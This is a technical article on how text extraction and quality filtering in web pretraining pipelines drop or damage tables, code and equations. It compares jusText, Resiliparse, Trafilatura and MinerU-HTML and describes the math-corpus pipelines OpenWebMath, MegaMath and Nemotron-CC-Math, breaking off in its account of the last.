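# How text extraction and quality filtering remove valuable pages from web pretraining data

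## How web pages become training text

The first and longest stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Most of that text comes from web pages. In Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, web pages supply 76 percent of the pretraining tokens, the word pieces in which developers count text (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

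Developers collect web pages as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display and where. Before training can start, a chain of programs called a pipeline has to extract plain text from the HTML and decide whether to keep it. Both steps discard a lot of material, most of which isn't worth keeping, but they also remove some that is valuable. Mathematics, program code and tables are damaged more than ordinary prose because much of their meaning depends on symbols and layout.

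### The crawl and its two file formats

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007. Its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages. The newest crawl captured 2.20 billion pages from 6 to 19 November, according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

One of the archived pages is Wikipedia's article on Saturn, which Common Crawl's *Get Started* uses as its sample. The crawler requests the page and stores the server's reply, including the raw HTML, in a WARC file. The HTML for Saturn is 634,511 bytes. Common Crawl then extracts the plain text with its own program and stores it in a WET file. The sample WET text for Saturn is 80,489 bytes, but it comes from an earlier capture, so the two sizes are only roughly comparable. The WET text has "Jump to content", "Main menu",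 "move to sidebar", "hide" and at least fifteen more menu entries between the title and the article.

WET files are attractive because they are small and their text is already extracted. For the whole November crawl, they take up 6.03 TiB compressed, against 87.78 TiB for WARC. But they also contain boilerplate, which is any part of a page outside the main content, such as menus, footers and advertisements. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that WET text kept too much of it. They extracted the text again from the WARC files with a program called Trafilatura and trained small models (1.7 billion parameters, 28 billion tokens) on each version. The models trained on the WARC text were clearly better. Developers of newer corpora mostly start from WARC files too, and usually extract the text with Trafilatura, Resiliparse or jusText.

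Even a WARC file can lack text that a visitor would see. Common Crawl truncates pages at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so the end of a very long page may be missing. A browser also needs more than fifty additional files, on average, to display a page, according to *ClueWeb22* (2022). Many open-source extractors use only the static HTML, so they miss any text that a script would have fetched.

### From plain text to training mixture

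The extracted text now goes through a series of tests, whose order varies from one pipeline to the next.

In language identification, a small classifier estimates the probability that a text is in English, or whichever language the developers want. The pipeline sets aside texts that score below a threshold, which is 0.65 in both FineWeb and Olmo 3.

Rule-based filters measure a document's word count, its proportion of symbols, and its share of repeated lines. They remove the whole document if it crosses a fixed threshold. Many pipelines copy the Gopher rules, which DeepMind first applied to MassiveWeb, the web corpus used to train its Gopher model. Other rules work on single lines, deleting phrases such as "items in cart" and keeping the rest of the page.

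Deduplication removes copies. There are copies of the Saturn article because Common Crawl has captured the page more than once and other sites mirror Wikipedia. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short fingerprint of each text and looking for matches. Most pipelines find near copies with a method called MinHash. Penedo and colleagues' version breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 14 groups of 8 fingerprint values from them. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in any one group. If a fraction *s* of the two documents' combined runs is common to both, the probability of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This probability is 77 percent at *s* = 0.75 and 5 percent at *s* = 0.5, so the method catches pages that differ only in a header or footer and mostly keeps pages that just quote each other.

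The pipeline then filters the text for quality. A perplexity filter rejects text that a small reference language model predicts poorly. A quality classifier is a model that scores each document by its similarity to examples labelled good, and the pipeline keeps only the documents with high scores. The Saturn article will probably pass both, because the perplexity filter in the widely used cc_net pipeline relies on a model trained on Wikipedia, and OpenAI included Wikipedia among the good examples for the classifier that filtered GPT-3's web data. Pages that look less like an encyclopedia article are at greater risk of removal.

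In the last step, developers choose the mixture, which is how much of each source and topic the model will train on. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, dropped the lowest-scoring 40 percent in each, and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

### How much goes: the Olmo 3 funnel

Ettinger and colleagues are among the few developers who publish what each step removes. They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls dated 2013 to 2024, and had 38.7 billion left before deduplication.

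| Step | Documents removed (billions) | Published share of pool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Length rules | 103.4 | 40.42 |
| Symbol rules | 56.5 | 22.1 |
| Repetition rules | 32.1 | 12.53 |
| Line deletion | 7.1 | 2.79 |
| English filter | 6.2 | 2.44 |
| Sentence rules | 9.3 | 3.65 |

The length, symbol and repetition rules alone took three documents in four.

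The paper gives the survival rate as 15.1 percent, but 38.7 billion divided by the stated starting count of 252.6 billion is 15.3 percent. The 216.9 billion removals and 38.7 billion survivors add up to 255.6 billion, and dividing by that total does give 15.1 percent. The paper doesn't explain the extra three billion, but they don't affect the overall picture. The paper is also inconsistent about the input, since Resiliparse runs on WARC files in the main text and on WET files in the appendix. WARC is almost certainly right, because Resiliparse is used here to extract text from HTML.

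The table counts each document against the step that removed it, even if a later step would have removed it as well, so it is an imperfect guide to why pages disappear. For example, the English filter accounts for only 2.44 percent of the Olmo 3 pool because the team ran it late (it was the slowest step, and the order makes no difference to what survives). *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the company BluBridge that identifies language near the start. Its extractor produced 279.5 billion tokens from one sample, of which 54.0 billion were English, so the language step set aside 81 percent. The two percentages use different units (documents and tokens) and come from different crawls, but the most likely reason for so wide a gap is the order of the steps. Olmo 3's length and symbol rules had presumably removed most of the foreign-language pages before the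 English filter ran.

Deduplication cut the 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, mostly in the first pass, which removed exact copies. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a similar drop from removing exact copies much earlier in processing, from 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. A URL blocklist then reduced the total to 39.1 billion. Losing a copy is harmless as long as one good copy stays. The final Olmo 3 mixture lists 3.15 billion web documents, or about one for every eighty that entered. The number of distinct pages may be lower still, because the count seems to include repeats. The same table lists more arXiv papers in the mixture than in the pool that supplied them.

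Most of what these steps remove is worthless. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that a significant fraction of crawled pages are machine-made spam, mainly keyword lists, boilerplate and strings of special characters. When Gowtham and colleagues added a standard set of whole-document filters to a pipeline that had only an address blocklist and language identification, the token yield fell by 45 percent, from 42.4 to 23.4 billion, and the average benchmark score of a 530-million-parameter model rose from 41.8 to 44.2. They then dropped one of those filters and more often cut bad lines out of pages instead of rejecting whole pages. The yield recovered to 27.2 billion and the score rose again to 45.5. These are a company's tests of its own product on a small model, so the exact gains deserve some caution, but they fit the idea that the standard filters are right about most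 pages and wrong about a minority worth keeping. A low survival rate is therefore not evidence of a fault, and the filters should be judged by which good pages they remove.

### Three kinds of loss

Good material can disappear in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Extraction can remove content even from pages that pass every filter. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that jusText generally removes tables altogether. An article on planetary orbits would enter the corpus with its paragraphs intact but without the tabulated numbers they refer to.

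Extraction can also corrupt the text it keeps. Li and colleagues found that Resiliparse sometimes merges the columns of a table, which keeps the numbers but makes it hard to tell what they measure. Common Crawl's WET files had an encoding fault for years. Until November 2016, according to Common Crawl's *Charset Detection Bug in WET Records*, the software failed to detect which character encoding a page used, so letters outside the basic alphabet could come out garbled. The old files are still in circulation. In March 2021, a user who had found especially bad damage in Norwegian and Swedish text asked which crawl was the first without the errors, and Nagel (2021), in *Character encoding errors in old dumps*, pointed to the 2016 fix.

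The pipeline can also reject a whole page. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, started from the filters of an open corpus called Dolma. One of these filters deletes lines without closing punctuation, then discards any document that has lost over half its lines. The study kept the first step but dropped the second, which threw out many valid texts because of leftover boilerplate. The paper doesn't give a count. A short, sound article under a long menu can be discarded this way because most of the page's lines are menu items, even if the filter deletes none of the article's sentences.

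The company Essential AI has labelled the first two kinds of damage in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), its corpus of 23.6 billion documents. One label covers extraction errors and another covers missing content. Rejected pages have no labels because they are no longer in the corpus.

### Why the loss is silent

These losses don't trigger errors. An extractor that drops a table still returns text, and a filter that rejects a good page has applied its rule correctly. The job finishes, and the developers see how many tokens are left.

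Hardly anyone reads the removed documents, either. At one second per document, reading the 216.9 billion that the Olmo 3 filters removed would take nearly 7,000 years. Reading a sample is feasible, but people need a reason to do it. Penedo and colleagues had one when deduplication helped their models less than they expected. They had deduplicated 96 crawls against one another, starting with the newest, so an old crawl lost every document with a near copy in a later one. The oldest crawls lost as much as 90 percent of their text. Models trained on the remaining text barely improved on models trained without any deduplication. So the team took one crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth that had survived and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text by itself. The model trained on the removed text was better. When the team looked at the two sets, the surviving text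 had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. They switched to deduplicating each crawl separately.

That mistake was large enough to hold down an average score, but losing equations or tables usually isn't. The eight benchmarks that Penedo and colleagues used to choose their filters cover common sense, science questions and general knowledge. None tests programming or reading tables, and only one includes mathematics, as a few of its many subjects. A pipeline could also lose nearly all of its mathematics with little change in token yield, because mathematics makes up less than 0.5 percent of Common Crawl by Essential AI's labels.

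Average test scores can hide large differences between text extractors. Li and colleagues ran the same pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, applied identical filters, and trained models on each result. No extractor won consistently on a standard set of language tests. Resiliparse and Trafilatura averaged 28.3 and 28.6 over three training runs each, a difference well within the noise. But 61 percent of the pages that survived extraction and filtering did so with only one of the three extractors. When the team trained models on pages chosen for their tables and tested them on questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse text scored 11.9, against 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText.

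## Choosing a text extractor: what each kind keeps and drops

Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText treat tables so differently because they separate content from boilerplate in different ways. All three read the page's HTML tags, which are markers that identify each part of the page, such as `<p>` for a paragraph, `<td>` for a table cell, `<nav>` for a menu, and `<pre>` for text whose spacing matters, usually code. Resiliparse relies mainly on the tags. jusText uses them to split the page into pieces, then counts the words in each piece. Trafilatura applies its own rules and can fall back on two other programs, including jusText. MinerU-HTML, a newer extractor from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses a small language model to label each piece.

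### jusText

Researchers at Masaryk University in Brno wrote jusText to clean web text for language research. The program removes tables by design, and the Natural Language Processing Centre's *JusText* lists them as non-grammatical text, along with menus and advertisements.

jusText first cuts the page into blocks at the tags where a browser would start a new line or box. Each paragraph, list item and table cell becomes a block, and so does a whole code listing inside `<pre>`. For each block, jusText measures the length, the share of characters inside links, and the share of stop words (very common words such as "the", "of" and "is"). It then gives the block the first label that fits. The default thresholds below come from *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, NVIDIA's documentation for the version in its data-processing toolkit.

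| Block | Label |
|---|---|
| More than 20% of characters in links | bad |
| Under 70 characters, with a link | bad |
| Under 70 characters, no link | short |
| Longer, under 30% stop words | bad |
| Longer, 30% to 32% stop words | near-good |
| Up to 200 characters, at least 32% stop words | near-good |
| Over 200 characters, at least 32% stop words | good |

A second stage classifies the short and near-good blocks as good or bad based on their neighbours. It takes four passes, according to the documentation for a Rust version, Docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0*. A short block becomes good if it sits between two good blocks, bad if it sits between two bad ones, and usually bad if it has one neighbour of each kind. jusText keeps the good blocks and drops everything else.

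A code listing is usually longer than 70 characters and has few stop words, so jusText labels it bad at the first stage, regardless of the surrounding text. Most table cells are too short for the stop-word test, so jusText classifies them by their links and neighbours. A cell that consists of a link is bad, and the plain cells beside it often become bad too. A table without links may survive between two long paragraphs, but only as a string of loose numbers, because jusText makes every cell a separate paragraph. When Li and colleagues collected pages with useful tables, they got 62 billion tokens from them with Resiliparse, 59 billion with Trafilatura and only 21 billion with jusText.

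### Resiliparse

By default, Resiliparse returns all of a page's visible text. The example page in its manual, *HTML2Text*, has a two-item menu, a heading, two lines of text, an image description and a copyright notice, and the default output includes all of them. The `main_content` setting removes navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some advertisements, and any hidden elements the program can detect without displaying the page. With this setting on, only the heading, the two lines and the image description remain from the example page.

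These rules depend on tags and simple text patterns, so they don't remove a table or code listing for lacking sentences. Python's indentation usually survives too. Resiliparse's programming reference, *HTML2Text*, explains that the `preserve_formatting` setting, which is on by default, keeps line breaks and the spacing inside `<pre>`. Turning it off puts the whole page on one line.

Resiliparse can make mistakes when a page's tags are misleading. Weights & Biases' *246*, notes from a manual comparison of extractors, describes its "blind trust on content tags". It discards noise inside an `<aside>` tag but keeps noise inside a tag meant for content. The notes also mention tables that it skipped or ran together. On a Pokémon wiki page that Li and colleagues processed, a move with power 80 and accuracy 90 percent came out as "08080" and "09090%", probably because the page stores a hidden sorting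 key, 080, in front of the visible 80, and Resiliparse joined the two.

Developers can also lose Resiliparse's advantage by accident. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* documents a wrapper that runs Resiliparse and then, by default, requires a stop-word share of at least 0.32. This is essentially jusText's test and is likely to remove code and tables that Resiliparse had kept.

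### Trafilatura

Trafilatura first uses its own rules to find the main part of the page. These rules cover more kinds of content than jusText's, including lists, tables and comments. Trafilatura then compares the result with the output of other extractors, which takes two steps in the current source code.

Trafilatura first compares its own text with the output of readability, a general-purpose article extractor. If one is more than twice as long as the other, Trafilatura keeps the longer one. Otherwise, it switches to readability's version if its own has no paragraph text or has more tables than paragraphs, provided that readability found a reasonable amount of text. Pages made up mostly of tables are therefore among those where Trafilatura is most likely to discard its own text.

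The second step runs jusText, with lower stop-word thresholds of 10 and 20 percent, if the chosen text is very short or still contains elements such as a footer, a figure or a button. When such elements are present, Trafilatura accepts jusText's version if the text it replaces is at most three times as long, so up to two thirds of the text can be lost. The developers tried limits from two to four. According to a comment in the code, jusText had wrongly replaced a better extraction on every page where the ratio was between three and four. jusText returns only plain paragraphs, so a table loses its rows and columns at this step even if its numbers are kept. Other content on the page can therefore determine whether the same table is extracted well or lost.

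When Trafilatura keeps a table, it converts the table to Markdown, a plain-text format that separates columns with vertical bars. The converted table can be missing cell contents. On the Pokémon page, Trafilatura kept the column headings but lost most of the rows.

In the examples that Li and colleagues print, Trafilatura kept code listings but collapsed their line breaks and indentation. One listing was a Python program with a comment on its second line. Python ignores everything from a `#` to the end of the line, so removing the line breaks turned most of the program into part of the comment.

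Users can shift the balance with a precision mode and a recall mode. According to the notes hosted by Weights & Biases, precision mode was good at removing noise but "fairly aggressive at times", and it left stray vertical bars around some text. Recall mode produced content similar to Resiliparse's, with less noise but still some obvious boilerplate.

### MinerU-HTML

Rules like these are hard to fix because a new rule for one kind of page may conflict with the old ones. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *AICC* for replacing the rules with a model that can improve with more training examples. Their extractor, MinerU-HTML, uses a 0.6-billion-parameter language model.

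MinerU-HTML first simplifies the page. It deletes scripts, styling, page headers and sidebars, then cuts the rest into blocks. A table stays in one piece unless it seems to serve only as layout. Long blocks are shortened to a sample, such as the first 200 characters of a paragraph. These steps reduce the average input from 44,706 tokens to 5,735. A model then labels each block "main" or "other". The software allows only these two labels, so the model can't invent text. Finally, the program uses the labels to select blocks from a second copy of the page that still has the full text.

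Running the model on every page would take too much compute, but most websites generate their pages from templates. MinerU-HTML groups similar pages within each subdomain, runs the model on one representative page, and turns its labels into rules about positions in the page's structure. An ordinary processor can apply those rules to the rest of the group. Ma and colleagues found about 1.2 billion groups among 300 billion pages, so the model has to process only 0.4 percent of them. At the average input length, that is still about 7 trillion tokens. A mistake on the representative page also spreads to the whole group, which has 250 pages on average.

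A second stage converts the selected HTML to Markdown and handles code, tables and equations separately. Simple tables become Markdown tables, tables with merged cells stay in HTML, and tables inside other tables become paragraphs.

The team ran MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura on the same two crawls and applied identical filters and deduplication. This left 372 billion tokens from MinerU-HTML and 317 billion from Trafilatura. They also had another language model compare 10,000 pairs of extractions. It preferred MinerU-HTML's version 72 percent of the time, after the results were weighted to match the whole corpus. Some of that preference may reflect length, because the judge tended to choose the longer version. MinerU-HTML won 75 to 98 percent of comparisons when its text was longer, and Trafilatura won 51 to 92 percent when its text was longer. The team also read examples themselves and found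 pages where Trafilatura had dropped much of the article and others where MinerU-HTML had missed part of it.

### One table and one code snippet

The outputs in this example are illustrations based on the rules and failures above, not results from running the programs. Suppose an article on orbits has this table between two long paragraphs, and the planet names are links.

| Planet | Distance (AU) | Period (years) |
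|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.58 | 29.45 |

The extractors might return the following:

```
jusText
    (nothing)

Trafilatura, table intact
    | Planet | Distance (AU) | Period (years) |
    |---|---|---|
    | Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 |
    | Saturn | 9.58 | 29.45 |

Trafilatura, cell contents lost
    | Planet | Distance (AU) | Period (years) |
    |---|---|---|
    | | | |
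    | | | |

Resiliparse, table intact
    Planet  Distance (AU)  Period (years)
    Jupiter  5.20  11.86
    Saturn  9.58  29.45

Resiliparse, columns merged
    Planet Distance (AU)Period (years)
    Jupiter 5.2011.86
    Saturn 9.5829.45
```

MinerU-HTML's output would look like Trafilatura's intact version, because the table has no merged cells. jusText classifies the two linked names as bad blocks. Each remaining cell has a bad block on at least one side, so jusText drops the whole table.

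The article also has a short Python function that calculates the period from the distance:

```
def orbit_years(au):
    if au <= 0:
        raise ValueError("bad distance")
    return au ** 1.5
```

jusText would drop it. The function has 82 characters without its indentation, so it is long enough for the stop-word test, and "if" is the only obvious stop word among its 13 words. That is 8 percent, far below the required 30. Resiliparse would return the four lines as they are, and MinerU-HTML would return them inside a Markdown code block. Trafilatura might produce this:

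```
def orbit_years(au): if au <= 0: raise ValueError("bad distance") return au ** 1.5
```

All the symbols are there, but Python can't run it.

The real failures that Li and colleagues describe come from Resiliparse 0.14.5, Trafilatura 2.0.0 and jusText 3.0.2. Later releases may behave differently.

### Yield, speed and scores

Developers have mostly chosen extractors by reading samples and comparing speed or token yield, since benchmark scores differed little between them. RefinedWeb and FineWeb use Trafilatura. DCLM uses Resiliparse because it is faster. Nemotron-CC uses jusText, which left more tokens than Trafilatura after a classifier had selected educational pages. Older corpora such as C4 and RedPajama used the text already extracted in Common Crawl's WET files.

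But yield also depends on the filters applied after extraction. When Li and colleagues applied DCLM's filters to the same pages, 193 billion tokens remained with Resiliparse, 135 billion with Trafilatura and 124 billion with jusText. jusText therefore yielded slightly less than Trafilatura, the reverse of what Nemotron-CC's developers found. A team that cares about yield should measure it with its own filters in place.

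Two further comparisons come from one company, BluBridge. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens from each extractor. For the FLUX pipeline in March 2026, Gowtham and colleagues used a 530-million-parameter model and 10.6 billion tokens, and timed the extractors on 10,000 WARC files. They also tested their own extractor, Apex, which is built on Resiliparse's HTML parser but selects parts of the page by text density, share of links and depth in the page's structure.

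| Extractor | English tokens, FLUX (billions) | Runtime, FLUX (hours) | Score, FLUX | Kept after filters, Blu-WERP | Score, Blu-WERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 54.6 | 6.63 | 40.89 | 19.44% | 44.02 |
| Apex | 54.0 | 4.31 | 41.23 | – | – |
| Trafilatura | 35.5 | 47.33 | 43.30 | 43.25% | 44.29 |
| jusText | – | – | – | 49.96% | 44.74 |
| WET text | – | – | – | – | 40.57 |

Trafilatura took seven times as long as Resiliparse. On a sample ten times the size, Trafilatura would take about 20 days on the same machine, and Resiliparse under three. Trafilatura also produced a third less English text, but the model trained on that text scored 2.4 points higher.

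That lead may not last through a full pipeline. The FLUX scores come from text that had not yet gone through the main quality filters, which remove much of the boilerplate that Resiliparse lets through. Gowtham and colleagues write that filtering largely cancelled the advantage jusText had given Blu-WERP at extraction. Resiliparse and Trafilatura likewise had nearly identical averages after DCLM's filters.

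The Blu-WERP percentages give the share of each extractor's own output that passed the filters, so they don't show how much text remains. Resiliparse outputs much more text before filtering, so it can have the lowest percentage and still leave the most tokens, as it did with DCLM's filters.

Neither set of scores is precise enough to rank extractors that score similarly. The three extractors in Blu-WERP are within 0.7 points of one another, and Li and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 on their own benchmarks when they repeated runs with a model of similar size. Only the WET text's deficit in Blu-WERP, at least 3.4 points, looks too large to be noise. The FLUX scores come from single runs. FLUX's yield for Apex is also uncertain, because the main text gives 279.5 billion tokens in all languages and the appendix gives 504.5 billion for a sample of the same size from the same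 crawl.

### What speaks for each choice

Resiliparse, with `main_content` and `preserve_formatting` both on, is probably the best default for a general corpus. It is fast, it left the most text after DCLM's filters, and it usually keeps tables and code in a usable form. Its output needs good filtering afterward, and someone should check the tables for merged columns.

Trafilatura produces cleaner text before any filtering, which matters most to a team that plans only light filtering and has the computing time to run it. It is risky for programming tutorials unless the team has checked that its version preserves indentation.

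jusText suits a corpus of ordinary prose. Developers who get their code and tables from other sources lose little by it, and Nemotron-CC shows that it can give a good yield with the right classifier. For technical pages it is the weakest of the three.

MinerU-HTML has the strongest design for structured content, but most of the evidence for it comes from its own developers. It also needs graphics processors and a system for grouping pages. A team that can't run it on a whole crawl could still use it on selected technical sites, where rule-based extractors do the most damage.

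## Keeping equations intact during extraction

Equations are harder to extract than code or tables because web pages store them in several different ways. A table is nearly always inside a `<table>` tag and a code listing is usually inside `<pre>`, but an equation may be plain text, a script, a tree of special tags or a picture. A program that handles one of these formats can miss the others. The meaning of an equation also depends on where its symbols are placed. If x² loses its superscript, it becomes x2, and if a fraction loses its bar, readers can't tell which symbols belong on top.

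When extraction damages an equation, the sentences around it usually survive, so the damage is easy to overlook. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh et al., 2025) shows several versions of a page from an online physics textbook. An exercise on the page asks how much ice melts in a day if the inside of an ice box is at 0 °C and the car around it is at 35 °C. In the version from an earlier corpus, OpenWebMath, the question stops at "kept in the trunk of a car at". Both temperatures are missing, so nobody could solve the exercise from that text, although it still includes the answer, 3.44 kg.

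### The forms an equation can take

Authors usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language with text commands such as `\frac` for a fraction. Kepler's third law, T² = 4π²a³/GM, relates the size *a* of a planet's orbit to the time *T* the planet takes to orbit its star. In LaTeX, this equation is `T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}`.

The block below gives eight ways a page can include the formula. Each entry shows the HTML the crawler would store (shortened in places), followed by the text an ordinary extractor would return. The outputs are illustrations based on how extractors treat each tag, not results from running an extractor.

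```
LaTeX between delimiters
  HTML  $T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}$
  text  $T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}$

Script tag
  HTML  <script type="math/tex">T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}</script>
  text  (nothing)

MathML
  HTML  <math><msup><mi>T</mi><mn>2</mn></msup><mo>=</mo>
        <mfrac>...</mfrac></math>
  text  T2=4π2a3GM
        (Trafilatura: nothing)

MathML with a LaTeX annotation
  HTML  <math>...<annotation encoding="application/x-tex">
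        T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}</annotation></math>
  text  T2=4π2a3GMT^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}
        (Trafilatura: nothing)

KaTeX output
  HTML  <span class="katex"><math>...</math>
        <span class="katex-html">...</span></span>
  text  T2=4π2a3GMT^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}T2=GM4π2a3
        (Trafilatura: T2=GM4π2a3)

Image
  HTML  <img src="latex.php?latex=T%5E2..."
        alt="T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}">
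  text  T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}
        (nothing, if the extractor ignores alt text)

Unicode characters
  HTML  T² = 4π²a³/GM
  text  T² = 4π²a³/GM

HTML superscripts
  HTML  T<sup>2</sup> = 4π<sup>2</sup>a<sup>3</sup>/GM
  text  T2 = 4π2a3/GM
```

LaTeX between delimiters is the most common form. The author types the formula between dollar signs or other markers, and the page loads a script called MathJax, which replaces it with a typeset equation in the reader's browser. Common Crawl stores the HTML from before any script runs, so its archive contains the LaTeX source instead of the typeset equation, and an extractor can return that source like any other text. Ma and colleagues count formulas reduced to raw LaTeX commands as damaged, but a language model can learn from LaTeX, and the three mathematical corpora described below are all designed to contain it.

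An extractor may mistake LaTeX for boilerplate. A long displayed equation in its own paragraph has almost no stop words, so jusText would label it as boilerplate. Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023), in *OpenWebMath*, rejected jusText because it discarded sections containing mathematics.

Some publishing software puts a formula's LaTeX in a script tag for MathJax to read. Extractors normally delete scripts because most are code for the browser, and this deletes the formula too.

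MathML describes an equation with nested tags, such as `<msup>` for a superscript and `<mfrac>` for a fraction. Removing the tags and keeping only the characters destroys this structure. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) reports that Trafilatura discards the whole `<math>` element. This is probably because `math` is on the editable list, described in Trafilatura's *Settings and customization*, of elements that the program removes along with their content. Taking `math` off the list would keep the characters, but the superscripts and fractions would still need converting.

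When KaTeX, an alternative to MathJax, runs in the browser, the archived page contains the delimited LaTeX. It can also run on the website's server, which then sends the equation as MathML with a LaTeX annotation, plus a second copy for display. An extractor that keeps everything returns the formula three times in a row. The display copy stores a fraction's denominator before its numerator, so an extractor that discards only the MathML would return the fraction upside down.

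Before browsers could typeset formulas, websites often showed them as images, and many blogs still do. The LaTeX is often in the image's alt text (the description a browser shows if the image doesn't load) or in its URL. Resiliparse can return the alt text, but without delimiters to mark it as a formula, and ordinary extractors ignore the URL.

Paster and colleagues published the share of OpenWebMath documents in which their code found each form. These are the main ones:

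| Form | Share of documents (%) |
|---|---|
| MathJax delimiters, within a line | 50.27 |
| MathJax delimiters, displayed | 23.37 |
| Images | 6.96 |
| MathML code | 3.28 |
| LaTeX annotation inside `<math>` | 2.35 |
| Script tags | 1.01 |

The percentages in the table describe a corpus that the same code helped select, so any form the code handled badly is probably more common on the web than in that corpus.

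### OpenWebMath: a rule for each form

OpenWebMath was an attempt to make an open equivalent of the web data behind Minerva, Google's 2022 mathematical language model. Minerva's developers extracted LaTeX from script tags and MathML annotations. When Paster and colleagues applied the same rules to Common Crawl, they found very few such tags. They suspect that Google saved its pages after running the scripts, when MathJax would already have converted the delimited LaTeX into easily found tags.

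On Common Crawl pages, the software has to find the delimiters itself. OpenWebMath's code first searches the page for the word "MathJax". If it doesn't find the word, it looks for common LaTeX commands, because a site may load MathJax under another name or from inside another script. It then reads the page's MathJax settings for any delimiters the site has chosen, adds them to a long default list, and treats the text between each pair of delimiters as an equation.

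Dollar signs complicate extraction because most MathJax pages use them as delimiters, but most dollar signs on the web are prices. If a page gives one book's price as $5 and another's as $10, an extractor could mistake the words between the two signs for a formula. The team therefore looked for other evidence that the page was mathematical: the MathJax script, LaTeX commands between the dollar signs, or the vocabulary of the surrounding text. The code also marks the remaining dollar signs so that they can't be confused with delimiters.

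The team found other forms by trial and error. They searched parts of Common Crawl for pages containing `\frac` from which their code had extracted no LaTeX, added rules for the forms they found, and repeated the process. The final rules cover image addresses, alternative text, annotations and several WordPress plugins. A style sheet converts plain MathML into LaTeX, and Resiliparse then extracts the main text. This was a sensible way to find missing rules, but it works only for forms that leave `\frac` somewhere in the HTML, so it can't reveal problems with plain MathML or Unicode.

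The textbook page about the ice box shows how extraction rules can fail on a page that mixes formula formats. Some of its formulas were text between `[latex]` markers, and most of the others were probably images. OpenWebMath kept the marked text, but the marked text for one formula was only an equals sign in LaTeX, so the corpus introduces the equation for heat conduction with "is given by" and then has only that sign.

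Running all these rules on every page would have taken a lot of computation, so a faster prefilter ran first. A page passed if its HTML had a math-related string such as "mathjax", "codecogs" or `<math`. Otherwise it needed one of the 100 most popular LaTeX symbols or a score of at least about 0.8 from MathScore, a classifier that estimates from the surrounding words whether a text is likely to contain LaTeX. Under 1 percent of Common Crawl passed, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the prefilter "may be too aggressive".

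The team applied MathScore again after extraction, before a loose perplexity filter. To be kept, a page needed a score above 0.17 if the code had found LaTeX and above 0.8 if it hadn't, so a whole page could be discarded because the code failed to recognise its equations. The team could afford only one full run and didn't test these choices against alternatives.

### MegaMath: rewriting the page before extraction

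Zhou and colleagues released MegaMath in April 2025. They built its web portion from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, and their main improvement was to convert equations before an extractor could damage them.

The software first parses the HTML into a tree of elements. It looks for MathML and KaTeX, takes the LaTeX from the annotation if there is one, and otherwise translates the MathML. It also turns `<sup>` and `<sub>` tags into LaTeX superscripts and subscripts, replaces mathematical Unicode characters with the corresponding LaTeX commands, and removes commands that affect only style. For Kepler's law in MathML, the software replaces the `<math>` element, which Trafilatura would have deleted, with ordinary text containing `T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{GM}`, which the extractor can process without any rules specific to mathematics.

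This conversion happens in two passes because the team wanted Trafilatura's cleaner output without running such a slow program on the entire crawl. The first pass uses Resiliparse, and a small classifier selects pages that look mathematical. After deduplication, the second pass returns to the original HTML of the remaining pages, converts the equations again and extracts the text with Trafilatura.

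To test the conversion, the team trained a small model on text from one 2024 snapshot. It did somewhat better with converted equations than with plain Trafilatura. Resiliparse kept more noise than Trafilatura when both started from converted pages, which supports running the second pass.

The paper doesn't list formulas stored as images among its conversions. This may be why MegaMath's version of the ice-box exercise has the same gaps as OpenWebMath's, including both missing temperatures. Converting the page first protects the equations the software recognises, but someone still has to write a rule for each form an equation can take.

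### Nemotron-CC-Math: rendering the page as text

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to avoid writing those rules. Websites keep changing how they display mathematics, so any fixed set of rules will eventually miss something. Their pipeline renders each page with Lynx, a text-only browser, and then uses a language model to clean up the result.

Lynx follows the page's layout instructions, so it keeps line breaks and indentation. It doesn't separate the main content from the rest of the page, so the output samples in the paper include menus, button labels and a request to enable JavaScript to see the comments. That request appears because Lynx doesn't run the page's scripts, which also leaves delimited LaTeX in its original form. On the ice-box page, Lynx returned the temperatures and equations that the other two pipelines lost, probably because it prints an image's alt text in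 place of the image.

Lynx's output is still messy. The ice box's area appears as "0.950 m 20.950 m 2", apparently because the page contains two copies of the value. OpenWebMath and MegaMath have nearly the same string. The NVIDIA team passes the Lynx text to Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and instructs it to remove boilerplate, preserve all mathematics and write the mathematics in standard LaTeX. Phi-4 corrected the duplicated area to 0.950 m², which would be hard to do with a general rule.

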